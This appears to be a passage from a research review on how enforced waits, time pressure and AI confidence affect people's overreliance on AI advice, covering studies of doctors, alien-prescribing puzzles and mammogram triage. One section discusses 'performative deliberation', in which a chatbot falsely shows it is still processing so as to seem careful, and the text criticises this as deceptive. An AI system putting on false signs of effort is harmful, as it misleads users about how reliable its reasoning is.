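A rise in trust could cancel the benefit of the extra thought. Suppose people accept 60% of an AI's wrong recommendations, and thinking during a wait would lower this to 50%. If the wait also makes the AI seem more careful, and this raises acceptance of all its recommendations by 10 percentage points, overreliance returns to 60%. Overall accuracy might still rise because people would also accept more correct advice. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would then conclude that the wait had made people more critical.

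The trust ratings in the meal experiment show no sign that this happened. But the experiment did not compare waits with and without the processing message, so it cannot show what the message contributed.

How people spend the wait also matters. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it had affected their use and opinion of the chatbot. Forty-three took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and only five described using the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. They weren't asked directly how they spent the wait, so others may have used the time without mentioning it. Even so, these answers are very different from the reflection described in Park and colleagues' interviews. A person who has asked a chatbot for a slogan usually has no answer of their own to check during the wait.

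### Presenting a delay as processing

If the advice is ready but the screen says the AI is still working, the message is false. Tan and colleagues call this "performative deliberation", a term from a classification of deceptive chatbot designs. It covers hesitation, slow pacing and similar cues that imitate mental effort and lead people to overestimate a system's reasoning. Tan and colleagues worry most about novices, who may be more likely than experts to trust a slow answer too much.

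A designer might argue that the deception is kind because it is meant to prevent mistakes. Tan and colleagues take this argument seriously, but say that it depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists. An enforced wait has an obvious one, since the designer could tell people that the advice will appear in 30 seconds to give them time to reach their own view.

If the wait works by giving people time to think, honest wording shouldn't make it much less effective, and may help by telling them what the time is for. Honest wording would weaken a wait that works by making the AI look diligent, but that appearance also makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. The better argument for the false message is that people may resent a deliberate delay more than a technical one. An experiment could test this by changing only the message.

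Tan and colleagues recommend telling users when a delay is deliberate, or letting them control it. They also suggest that makers of writing assistants might slow down answers on purpose, because quick answers seem shallow. These two recommendations don't fit together well. If the model would have given the same answer after two seconds, people who rate it as more thoughtful after nine are making a mistake that the designer has caused.

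A delay can also do direct harm when time is short. Tan and colleagues give healthcare, finance and safety as examples of fields where even a small artificial wait could be risky.

### Doctors told to slow down

Researchers in medical education have tested whether extra time helps doctors without AI, so a doctor's opinion of a machine could not affect the results. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to 204 residents (qualified doctors still in training). They told the 2010 group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 2011 group to be careful, thorough and reflective. The 2011 group spent 20 seconds longer on each case and was no more accurate.

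Because the groups came from different years, one might simply have been better than the other. *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. *The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (Monteiro, 2013) gives the details. Doctors in the fast group imagined a busy emergency department with a backlog of patients, had about 30 minutes for 20 cases and saw a running timer. The slow group had 45 minutes and instructions to consider all the data. On half the cases, a simulated page and a multiple-choice question interrupted the doctors.

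| Change | Time per case | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be thorough instead of quick (Norman and colleagues) | 69 to 89 seconds | 44.5% to 45.0% |
| Given slow instead of fast instructions (Monteiro and colleagues) | 55 to 73 seconds | Residents 43% in both; physicians 70% to 71% |
| Interrupted during the case (Monteiro and colleagues) | About 8 seconds longer | Residents 44% to 43%; physicians 70% in both |

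All three changes affected time, and none significantly affected accuracy. Monteiro calculated that the trial could detect a difference of four percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Experience mattered far more, as the emergency physicians were about 27 percentage points more accurate than the residents, and faster.

Extra time doesn't give doctors knowledge they lack. A doctor who has not recognised a disease after 55 seconds with all the information on the screen may do no better after 73. The doctors in Norman and colleagues' study also seem to have slowed down without being told to. They spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong, presumably because those cases were harder.

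These results don't rule out a benefit from waiting for AI advice, because the trials included no wrong suggestions. In the meal experiment, wrong advice misled many people who could probably have found the answer alone. A pause may help with that kind of error.

Teaching doctors to interrupt their own thinking has not clearly worked better than telling them to slow down. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on how to counter two common biases: stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, and choosing a common disease when the right answer is a rare one. Another 46 students had no seminar. More than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis when there was one to find. In both groups,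 45% identified the rare disease.

The students also had trouble judging when to keep looking for another diagnosis. On cases with only one correct diagnosis, 64% of the trained group and 77% of the others named a second, incorrect one. None of these differences between the groups was significant, but the trial was not randomised and could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. It also tested whether students would remember a technique weeks later, whereas software forcing functions appear at the moment of decision and do not depend on memory.

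The wider evidence is more favourable. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed 28 studies of attempts to improve how doctors and trainees reason. They found that cognitive forcing strategies improved accuracy, and that guided reflection was the most consistently successful approach, across five studies. In guided reflection, doctors typically list the findings that support their diagnosis and those that don't fit it, then do the same for the alternatives. Like an instruction to be careful, this takes extra time, but it also gives doctors a specific task.

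The studies in the review used very different measures and mostly involved doctors early in their careers. Later results have not all been positive. In one trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield taught doctors the mnemonic SLOW as a prompt to stop and think about a case, but *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that it made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more than novices, who already reason slowly and consciously because they have few patterns to recognise. If so, tests on students and residents may understate how much such techniques could help experienced doctors.

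## Giving more time to the cases where the AI is unsure

The doctors in these trials got the same extra time, or the same instruction to slow down, on every case. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes giving some cases more time than others. In its example, software scans tens of thousands of company invoices a day for signs of fraud. Even if it flags only a small fraction, experts cannot study every flagged invoice closely. The AI's confidence can help them decide which ones to spend more time on, since the AI is presumably wrong more often when it is unsure.

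In this proposal, the person sees the advice from the start, as in any AI-first design, and the designer chooses only how long the person has for each case. The idea rests on the claims that people who see the advice first give it too much weight and that they give it less weight when they have more time.

### A model of anchoring on the AI

The model covers decisions with two possible answers, A and B. An unbiased person would start with the odds of A before looking at the case (the prior ratio), multiply them by how strongly the evidence favours A, and multiply again by how strongly the AI's output favours A. This is Bayes' theorem, with the simplifying assumption that people treat the evidence and the AI's output as independent clues to the answer. Rastogi and colleagues add bias by raising each ratio to a power:

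odds of A over B = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ.

The person chooses A if the odds are above 1. When all three powers equal 1, there is no bias. If the person anchors on the AI, β is above 1 and the AI's output counts for more than it should. The formula can also describe other biases, such as confirmation bias, where γ is above 1 and people hold on too firmly to what they already believed.

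Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the outset, the evidence favours A by 3 to 1, and the AI's output favours B by 2 to 1. The prior ratio is then 1 and the AI ratio for A is 1/2. With α and γ at 1, the choice depends on β:

| β | Odds of A over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anchoring) | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | A |
| 2 (anchoring) | 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75 | B |

The evidence is the same in both rows. The choice flips when 2^β equals 3, at a β of about 1.6.

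Nobody can observe β directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measure how often people agree with the AI, but other things can raise agreement too. If a hurried person skims the case and α falls to 0.5, the evidence counts for only about 1.7 to 1, and the person chooses B even without anchoring. Overestimating the AI's accuracy has the same effect. If an AI is right two times in three, the correct odds are 2 to 1, but someone who thinks it is right 85% of the time will give it odds of nearly 6 to 1 and reasonably choose B. Participants in both of the paper's experiments were told that the AI was 85% accurate when it was much worse, so some of what the paper calls anchoring may be misplaced trust.

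### Why more time might reduce anchoring

Rastogi and colleagues rely on an account of anchoring that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974. People start at the anchor, in this case the AI's answer, and adjust away from it, but they stop too early because adjusting takes effort. More time can therefore help them, which it would not do if they simply stayed at the AI's answer.

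*Pause before action* (Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda, 2025) describes a computational version of this account. In it, a person repeatedly considers a small change to their current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value seems more probable. After enough steps, the starting point (the anchor) no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes time, so it can be sensible to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

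*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested whether people adjust less from a starting guess when they are penalized for taking time. Participants predicted when a passenger would board a bus, and in some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took. The 24 people in the first analysis moved 50.7% of the way from their starting guess to the right answer when there was no time penalty, but only 31.0% when there was one. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the starting guess, confirmed the pattern.

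Other evidence goes against this account. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (end of 2025), reported four studies with 898 people that could not confirm that less time draws estimates closer to an anchor. In the two studies that allowed faster answers, through a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared. This raises doubts about the explanation from Rastogi and colleagues, whose task is also a choice between two options. However, the anchors in this research are more or less random numbers, whereas an AI's prediction carries some information. Extra time could also help simply because people need time to read the case.

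### Rejecting reversed predictions

In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and parents' jobs. They practised on 15 students, learning the right answer each time, and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen.

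In eight of the 36 cases, all moderately difficult, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Workers saw the cases in blocks of nine, with two reversed predictions in each block, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They could not move on until the time was up, so the time limit was also an enforced wait.

Overreliance, measured as the share of reversed predictions that workers accepted, fell from 52% when they had 10 seconds to 33% when they had 25. The estimated drop was one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so the benefit could range from negligible to large.

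On the other 28 cases, workers disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. There is therefore no sign that more time led to underreliance, where people reject good advice. But the AI's accuracy over all 36 cases (58.3%) implies that it was wrong on seven of these 28. Even if every disagreement had been about one of those seven, workers would have caught only about 40% of them. Extra time helped people reject errors that the researchers had planted in cases where the facts pointed to a different answer, but there is no sign that it helped with errors the AI made by itself.

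The compulsory wait may also have contributed. Answering early saved workers no time, which removed one reason not to check the AI's answer. Without such a wait, an invoice reviewer with 25 seconds per invoice and a full queue could accept the AI's answer after five seconds and move on.

### The rule and its proof

Extra time is useful only if it prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a longer look lowers overreliance by 20 percentage points but raises underreliance by five. Accuracy then changes by

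20 × (1 − a) − 5 × a points.

People gain five points when the AI is 60% likely to be right, break even at 80%, and lose two and a half points at 90%.

Rastogi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule with two levels. Every high-confidence case gets the shortest time allowed, and the low-confidence cases share the rest equally. If p is the share of low-confidence cases, the two times must satisfy

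p × (time for low confidence) + (1 − p) × (time for high confidence) = average time available.

If the average time per case is 17.5 seconds and high-confidence cases get the minimum of 10, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds when half the cases are low-confidence. If only a quarter were low-confidence, each would get 40 seconds.

The proof that this rule is optimal assumes that more time never lowers the accuracy of the person working with the AI on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. Moving time from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one then cannot reduce accuracy on either, so high-confidence cases should get as little time as possible, and neither equal nor random times can do better.

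The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The second assumption is especially strong, because it means that looking more closely at a confident prediction never helps and may do harm. Taken literally, it implies that nobody should look at those cases at all. Rastogi and colleagues keep the minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is unreliable.

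If time helps on both kinds of case, the best split depends on where an extra second helps more. The first few seconds may help the most. In an experiment without AI by Shirasuna and colleagues, people judged whether more than half the squares in a grid were black. A compulsory one-second wait raised accuracy on difficult grids from 67% to 75%. A 2.5-second wait raised it to 78%, which was not significantly better, and people found it more irritating. If reviewing cases works the same way, taking seconds from a short review could lower accuracy more than adding them to a long review would raise it.

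### Five groups with different time limits

The second experiment, with 479 people, tested the rule on 40 students. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven of the ten facts, so that participants had information it lacked. Its confidence was at least 75% for half of the students.

One group worked without AI. The other four saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per case, divided among the cases in different ways. One of these groups also saw a label saying whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high".

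| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with label | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right on 60% of cases. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups that used it, and the most accurate of them only matched the people who had no AI.

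When the AI was both unsure and wrong, the policy with the label had a statistically significant lead over the other three AI groups (last column). The same times without the label gained only about one point over equal time, so the extra seconds did little unless people knew why they had them. The label might even have worked by itself, but no group had the label with equal time to test this.

Seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy far more than extra time raised it. People who had no AI and people in the unlabelled confidence group both spent 25 seconds on these cases, but the second group's accuracy was 24 points lower. Hiding the AI's answer whenever it is unsure could prevent some of these errors, but it would also hide good advice. The AI was right on 70% of its confident cases and 60% of all cases, so it was right on about half of the unsure ones.

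Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was both unsure and wrong on only about a quarter of the 40 cases. The labelled group beat the equal-time group by about seven points on these cases, which would add less than two points to overall accuracy. The actual overall difference was 0.4 points, so the labelled group may have done slightly worse on the other cases, or the shortfall may be due to chance.

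Under the unlabelled policy, people unexpectedly agreed with fewer of the AI's confident predictions, 84% compared with 88% under equal or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the policy taught people to distrust the AI, because they had time to examine it closely only where it was weakest. The short limit is a less likely cause, since the random group also had 10 seconds on about half of its cases. Time pressure can still change which kind of help works best, which *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, investigates. Contrary to the theory, cutting the time for confident cases did not protect accuracy on them.

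### An AI that is confident and wrong

The rule gives people the least time on cases where the AI is confident but wrong. These made up about six of the AI's 16 errors in the second experiment. The AI was also overconfident. The researchers chose cases with evenly spread confidence, so its confidence in the upper half should have averaged about 87%, but it was right on only 70% of those cases.

The first experiment's figures give a rough idea of the cost. People accepted 52% of the planted errors at 10 seconds and 33% at 25, so they would accept about 42% at 17.5 seconds. If the same rates held for all 16 errors, people would accept the following numbers of wrong predictions:

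| Where the 16 errors fall | Equal time | Time by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsure, 6 confident (as in the experiment) | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 8 unsure, 8 confident | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 6 unsure, 10 confident | 6.8 | 7.2 |

When there are equal numbers of confident and unsure cases, giving more time to the unsure ones catches more errors than equal time does only if the unsure cases contain more errors. Even with the experiment's split, this rule would prevent less than half an error in 40 cases.

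The harm from this rule also depends on whether people could have caught the AI's confident errors. In the second experiment, the group without AI was right on only 29.8% of these cases, much worse than guessing, presumably because the facts that misled the AI misled people too. More time would probably have helped little. The harm is greater when the person knows something the AI doesn't. An auditor might recognise a new type of fraud that resembles honest invoices in the AI's training data, but the rule would allow only a glance at it.

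An AI's certainty can also reassure the person who is supposed to check it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The effect was small. Among people who saw no explanation, for example, average confidence was 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.68 when it was not.

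Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a model of how much checking is worthwhile, which shows what happens when the stated error rate is wrong. If an AI's draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. When an undetected error would cost c minutes later and repairing it now costs R, the best checking time is

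V = κ × ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R),

where q is the chance that the draft is wrong. Below q†, checking is not worth the time.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. A draft with a 30% chance of error should then get about 18 minutes of checking, and one with a 3% chance about six. If the AI reports 3% when the true figure is 30%, the reviewer saves nearly 12 minutes but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the later losses from those errors, the reviewer is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. Overstating the risk tenfold leaves the reviewer only about seven minutes worse off. A designer who doubts the AI's confidence figures should therefore allow too much time for confident cases rather than too little.

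Lijo tested part of this model on AI reviewers. When a reviewer knew the drafts' true error rate, it passed no wrong figures. When it was told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. This doesn't establish how people would respond.

### Later ways to divide human attention

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands studied an extreme form of this rule in breast screening. They used an AI that estimates both the chance of cancer and its own uncertainty. Two radiologists read a mammogram only if the AI is unsure, and otherwise the AI decides alone. The Radiological Society of North America describes the results in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half.

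| | Two radiologists read every case | Two radiologists read only unsure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |

This result is much better than in the student experiments, partly because the AI's uncertainty was a better indicator of when it might be wrong. Verboom says the predicted chance of cancer is not always a good guide to certainty by itself, because such models tend to be overconfident. The researchers therefore compared several measures of uncertainty and chose one calculated from the AI's scores for the most suspicious region of the image.

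The new strategy would have missed one cancer that was found in screening. The AI gave a 52-year-old woman a low score and classed its prediction as certain, so no radiologist would have seen her images. In the actual screening, the first radiologist also found nothing suspicious, but the second did, and a further review led to her recall and a diagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer.

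The study reused radiologists' past decisions, so it could not test whether seeing an AI's answer would have influenced them. It supports using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review, but provides no evidence that extra time counteracts anchoring.

Confidence was a much poorer guide in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on reasoning, factual questions and spotting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from small groups of people was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain the study could not distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better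 than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Low confidence may just mean that a question is hard for everyone. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people without help were right 28.4% of the time. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI was right, but their 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not significant. Sending doubtful cases to people therefore brought little benefit, because most of their gain came from accepting good advice. The participants were not experts, and experts might know more than the AI on such questions.

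Other schemes direct human attention to parts of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) splits the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and experimental design, and sends human reviewers to those where the AI is most uncertain. An AI may assess a paper's experiments reliably but be unsure whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, so relying on a single confidence figure for the whole paper would waste some of the reviewer's time.

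*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes a system that learns which tasks need the most correction by comparing human labels with the AI's predictions, rather than relying on the AI's stated confidence. As it learns, it assigns more of the remaining human checks to those tasks. To reach the same error as dividing checks equally, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. The method is designed to correct estimates across many items, so it does not identify which individual predictions are wrong, but it could reveal that an AI is confidently mistaken about a whole category of invoices.

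This kind of learning requires people to check some of the cases where the AI is confident properly, and they may have to check many. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row carefully and find no errors to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was low enough to stop checking.

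## Logic puzzles under a clock, and systems that choose whom to slow down

A rule that sets review time by the AI's confidence treats every reviewer alike, although some people accept bad advice far more often than others. A designer also needs to know the downsides of the extra time, which the meal experiment did not measure. Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and overreliance in two experiments with logic puzzles, with and without a clock on the screen. Later researchers used the same kind of data to build software that decides when to show a person advice and when to hold it back.

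### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Participants played a doctor who prescribed one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and a "treatment plan", a set of rules that applied only to that alien. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also worked, because brain fog led to broken bones, and broken bones with thirst and vomiting called for vitamins. Tranquilizers were the best answer because they used four of the alien's symptoms and vitamins used only three.

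Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine, half a point for one that worked but was not the best, and nothing for any other choice. "Accuracy" in these experiments is the average score, so it is not quite the share of right answers.

A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an accuracy of 70%. Its explanation named a linking symptom, such as low blood pressure. With that hint, people can quickly check whether the medicine works, but they have to try the others to find out whether it is the best. Swaroop and colleagues counted agreement with a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance. That is a strict standard, since a hurried person who confirms that a medicine works and moves on may have made a sensible choice.

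One group had no AI, one worked AI-first and one worked judgment-first. A fourth, "mixed" group got one of these three conditions at random for each puzzle. People under time pressure saw one clock for the whole shift and another that counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero, but people could carry on. In judgment-first, they got another 20 seconds on that clock to reconsider after seeing the advice.

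In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, with clocks in every other shift. Overreliance was 14 percentage points lower in judgment-first than in AI-first, both with clocks (42% against 56%) and without them (37% against 51%), but only the differences between judgment-first and the mixed group were significant. The design was also flawed because people who had worked against the clock kept up their pace after it disappeared, so the later shifts without clocks were not really free of pressure. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn a fast way of doing the task and keep using it even if it makes them less accurate.

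They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 new participants each worked a single 20-minute shift, either with the clocks or without them.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| AI-first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Judgment-first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **With clocks** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
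| AI-first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Judgment-first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without the clocks, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or overreliance. The judgment-first group took only three seconds longer than the AI-first group, presumably because people in the latter worked through most of the puzzle anyway. With the clocks, the AI-first group was significantly faster and significantly more overreliant than the judgment-first group, but the two-point difference in accuracy was not significant.

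Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points in the AI-first condition, a significant increase, and by eight points in judgment-first, an increase Swaroop and colleagues call marginal. This fits the cost-benefit account of overreliance, since checking the advice is a greater burden when time is short.

Overreliance fell by 15 points, but accuracy rose by only two. The AI's recommendation was second-best or wrong on 40% of puzzles, so the drop means about six fewer bad acceptances per 100 puzzles. If people had found the best medicine each time, they would have gained half a point for each second-best recommendation they rejected and a full point for each wrong one, raising accuracy by about 4.5 points. Some people may have rejected a poor recommendation and then made a poor choice themselves, or rejected some good advice. The averages are also too imprecise to rule out a true gain of zero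 or of 4.5 points.

### What the extra seconds cost

The group averages give a rough idea of what a person would get done in a 20-minute shift under time pressure. If half-credit answers count as half right and half wrong, the totals are as follows:

| In 20 minutes | AI-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered | 29 | 22 |
| Correct | 22 | 17 |
| Wrong | 8 | 5 |

People working judgment-first make two or three fewer errors than people working AI-first, but they also give about five fewer correct answers. The drop in errors comes mostly from answering fewer puzzles. Someone working AI-first who stopped after 22 puzzles would have made about 5.7 errors, compared with 5.2 for judgment-first, and would have had five minutes left.

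Which design is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an error subtracts k, and an unreached puzzle counts as 0. Using unrounded figures, AI-first scores 21.7 − 7.6k and judgment-first scores 16.6 − 5.2k. The two are equal when k is about 2.1, so AI-first is better if an error does less than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, and judgment-first is better if it does more. When k is above about 3.2, even judgment-first does more harm than good, and it would be better to leave the puzzles unanswered.

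That calculation suits work in which there are always more cases than anyone can handle, but in many jobs somebody eventually has to decide every case. At the speeds in the experiment, 100 puzzles would take about 68 minutes AI-first and 92 minutes judgment-first. If the difference in accuracy is real, the extra 23 minutes would add two points, or one for every 12 minutes. That would be a short time if each point were a dangerous prescription avoided, but a long time if it were a mislabelled photograph. A fast first decision also matters more in an emergency department, where other patients get worse while they wait.

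The choice is easier without time pressure, because judgment-first would add only about five minutes to 100 puzzles. Even a small benefit could justify that extra time, although the experiment did not find a significant one.

The puzzles may also understate how well judgment-first works. Swaroop and colleagues point out that each alien has new rules, so people may have to reason slowly from the start. If judgment-first works by interrupting quick, habitual judgment, it has less to interrupt here than in a task people do every day.

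### Hurrying the first answer or the second

A judgment-first decision has two stages, an initial answer and a chance to revise it, and time pressure can affect them differently. In a 2023 study, *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Shiye Cao, Catalina Gomez and Chien-Ming Huang shortened each stage separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, giving people less time for the initial answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, and giving them less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less. The effects also depended on the task.

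Time pressure may push people towards whichever answer they already have. In AI-first, that is the AI's answer, and overreliance rises. When people revise their answers in judgment-first, they already have their own, and they have little time to find out why the AI disagrees. A designer who adopts judgment-first and then rushes the revision to make up the lost time could therefore cause people to reject good advice.

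### People who keep accepting bad advice

In pilot studies, many participants told Swaroop and colleagues that they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. The researchers therefore split the participants in each experiment in half by how often they accepted flawed recommendations, and called the half who did so more often "overreliers". In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes strongly predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the clocks.

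Calling the difference a "trait" overstates the evidence, which shows only that it was stable for 20 minutes on one task. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict it. The paper also reports that overreliers were faster, but the correlations it gives (−0.04 and −0.02) are far too weak for the p-values printed beside them and are probably some other statistic.

Under all three AI designs, only the less reliant half of participants achieved complementarity. This is partly due to how the groups were defined, since people who accept fewer wrong answers tend to score higher. Swaroop and colleagues therefore sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their accuracy in the last ten. The pattern held, except that without the clocks, the less reliant people in AI-first were only marginally more accurate than people with no AI.

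Each person in the mixed group experienced every design, which allowed a closer comparison. On hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% with AI-first and 70% with judgment-first. On easy puzzles, they were similarly accurate with both designs and faster with AI-first. Less reliant people were about equally accurate with both designs on hard puzzles, so judgment-first mainly slowed them down.

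This suggests slowing down only the people who need it, and only on hard cases. But the 15-point gain comes from an exploratory analysis of perhaps 23 overreliers, who would each have seen about four hard puzzles in each design. The way people were sorted may also have inflated the gain. Someone who happened to accept several bad recommendations on AI-first puzzles was more likely to be labelled an overrelier, and the same mistakes lowered their AI-first score.

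Results from the mixed group also point to a possible problem for any system that varies its support. Without time pressure, people accepted flawed advice on AI-first puzzles significantly more often when only some of their puzzles were AI-first than when all of them were. Noti and Chen had earlier found the same "scarcity effect". If people value advice more when it is occasional, a system that hides its doubtful recommendations may make them less careful with the ones it shows. The effect disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

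### Finding overreliers with two trick questions

A system that slows down overreliers must first identify them. In most real work, nobody knows straight away which recommendations were wrong, so the system cannot count how many wrong ones a person accepted. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, solved this with "probe questions", puzzles with known answers on which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice.

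In the first study, 147 people treated aliens under time pressure, and every fourth puzzle in the first ten minutes was a probe. After two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, a statistical model could predict whether a person was an overrelier with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI or personality scores did not improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, presumably because on a hard puzzle even careful people may accept the AI's answer.

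The 92% figure may be too high. As the paper describes its analysis, overreliers were defined by their acceptance of flawed advice over the same ten minutes, so the answers to the probes may have counted towards the label they were meant to predict. Probes would also be harder to justify outside an experiment. A deliberately wrong recommendation about an imaginary alien harms no one, but a hospital would have to make sure that nobody acted on one.

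To decide what each group should see, Swaroop and colleagues used the results from the mixed group from 2024. For each combination of person, puzzle difficulty and AI certainty, they chose the most accurate design, or the fastest if accuracy was similar. The resulting policy gives overreliers AI-first when the AI is certain and no advice when it is uncertain. It does not slow them down with judgment-first, despite the earlier result on hard puzzles. The others get judgment-first on easy puzzles when the AI is certain, and AI-first otherwise.

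In the second half of the shift, some participants got their own group's policy, some got the other group's policy, and some got AI-first throughout. The table shows their accuracy compared with the AI's, in percentage points.

| | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Own group's policy | +4 | +3 |
| Other group's policy | +2 | 0 |
| AI-first throughout | −3 | +8 |

Overreliers did best with the policy designed for them, but its lead over AI-first was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and it did not clearly beat the policy designed for the other group. It took them almost no extra time, at 27 seconds per puzzle compared with 26 for AI-first. The others had their highest average with AI-first, though the differences among their three policies could easily be due to chance.

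The study was too small to be conclusive, so Swaroop and colleagues ran a second one that switched participants to a personal policy after just two probes. They compared this policy with AI-first, random support and the other group's policy. This time overreliers were more accurate with the personal policy, while the others did about equally well under every policy.

The gain therefore held for people who had not supplied the data used to create the policy, but they were solving the same kind of puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues expect a person's overreliance to depend on the task, so a system would have to test people again whenever their work changed.

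A more serious limitation is that the experimenters treated the AI as "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when it was best or second-best. The policy for hiding advice could therefore remove every wrong recommendation from the overreliers' screens without removing any good ones. Real confidence scores are much less reliable, as the experiments on dividing time by AI confidence showed, so a policy that used them would probably help less.

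### Learning from past decisions when to hold back advice

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used more information about the person and a wider choice of support. Reinforcement learning software learns which actions bring the most reward. The offline version learns from records of past actions, so it does not have to experiment on people while they work, and designers can inspect the result before anyone uses it. A revised manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describes the method in more detail. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), the work appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* in 2026.

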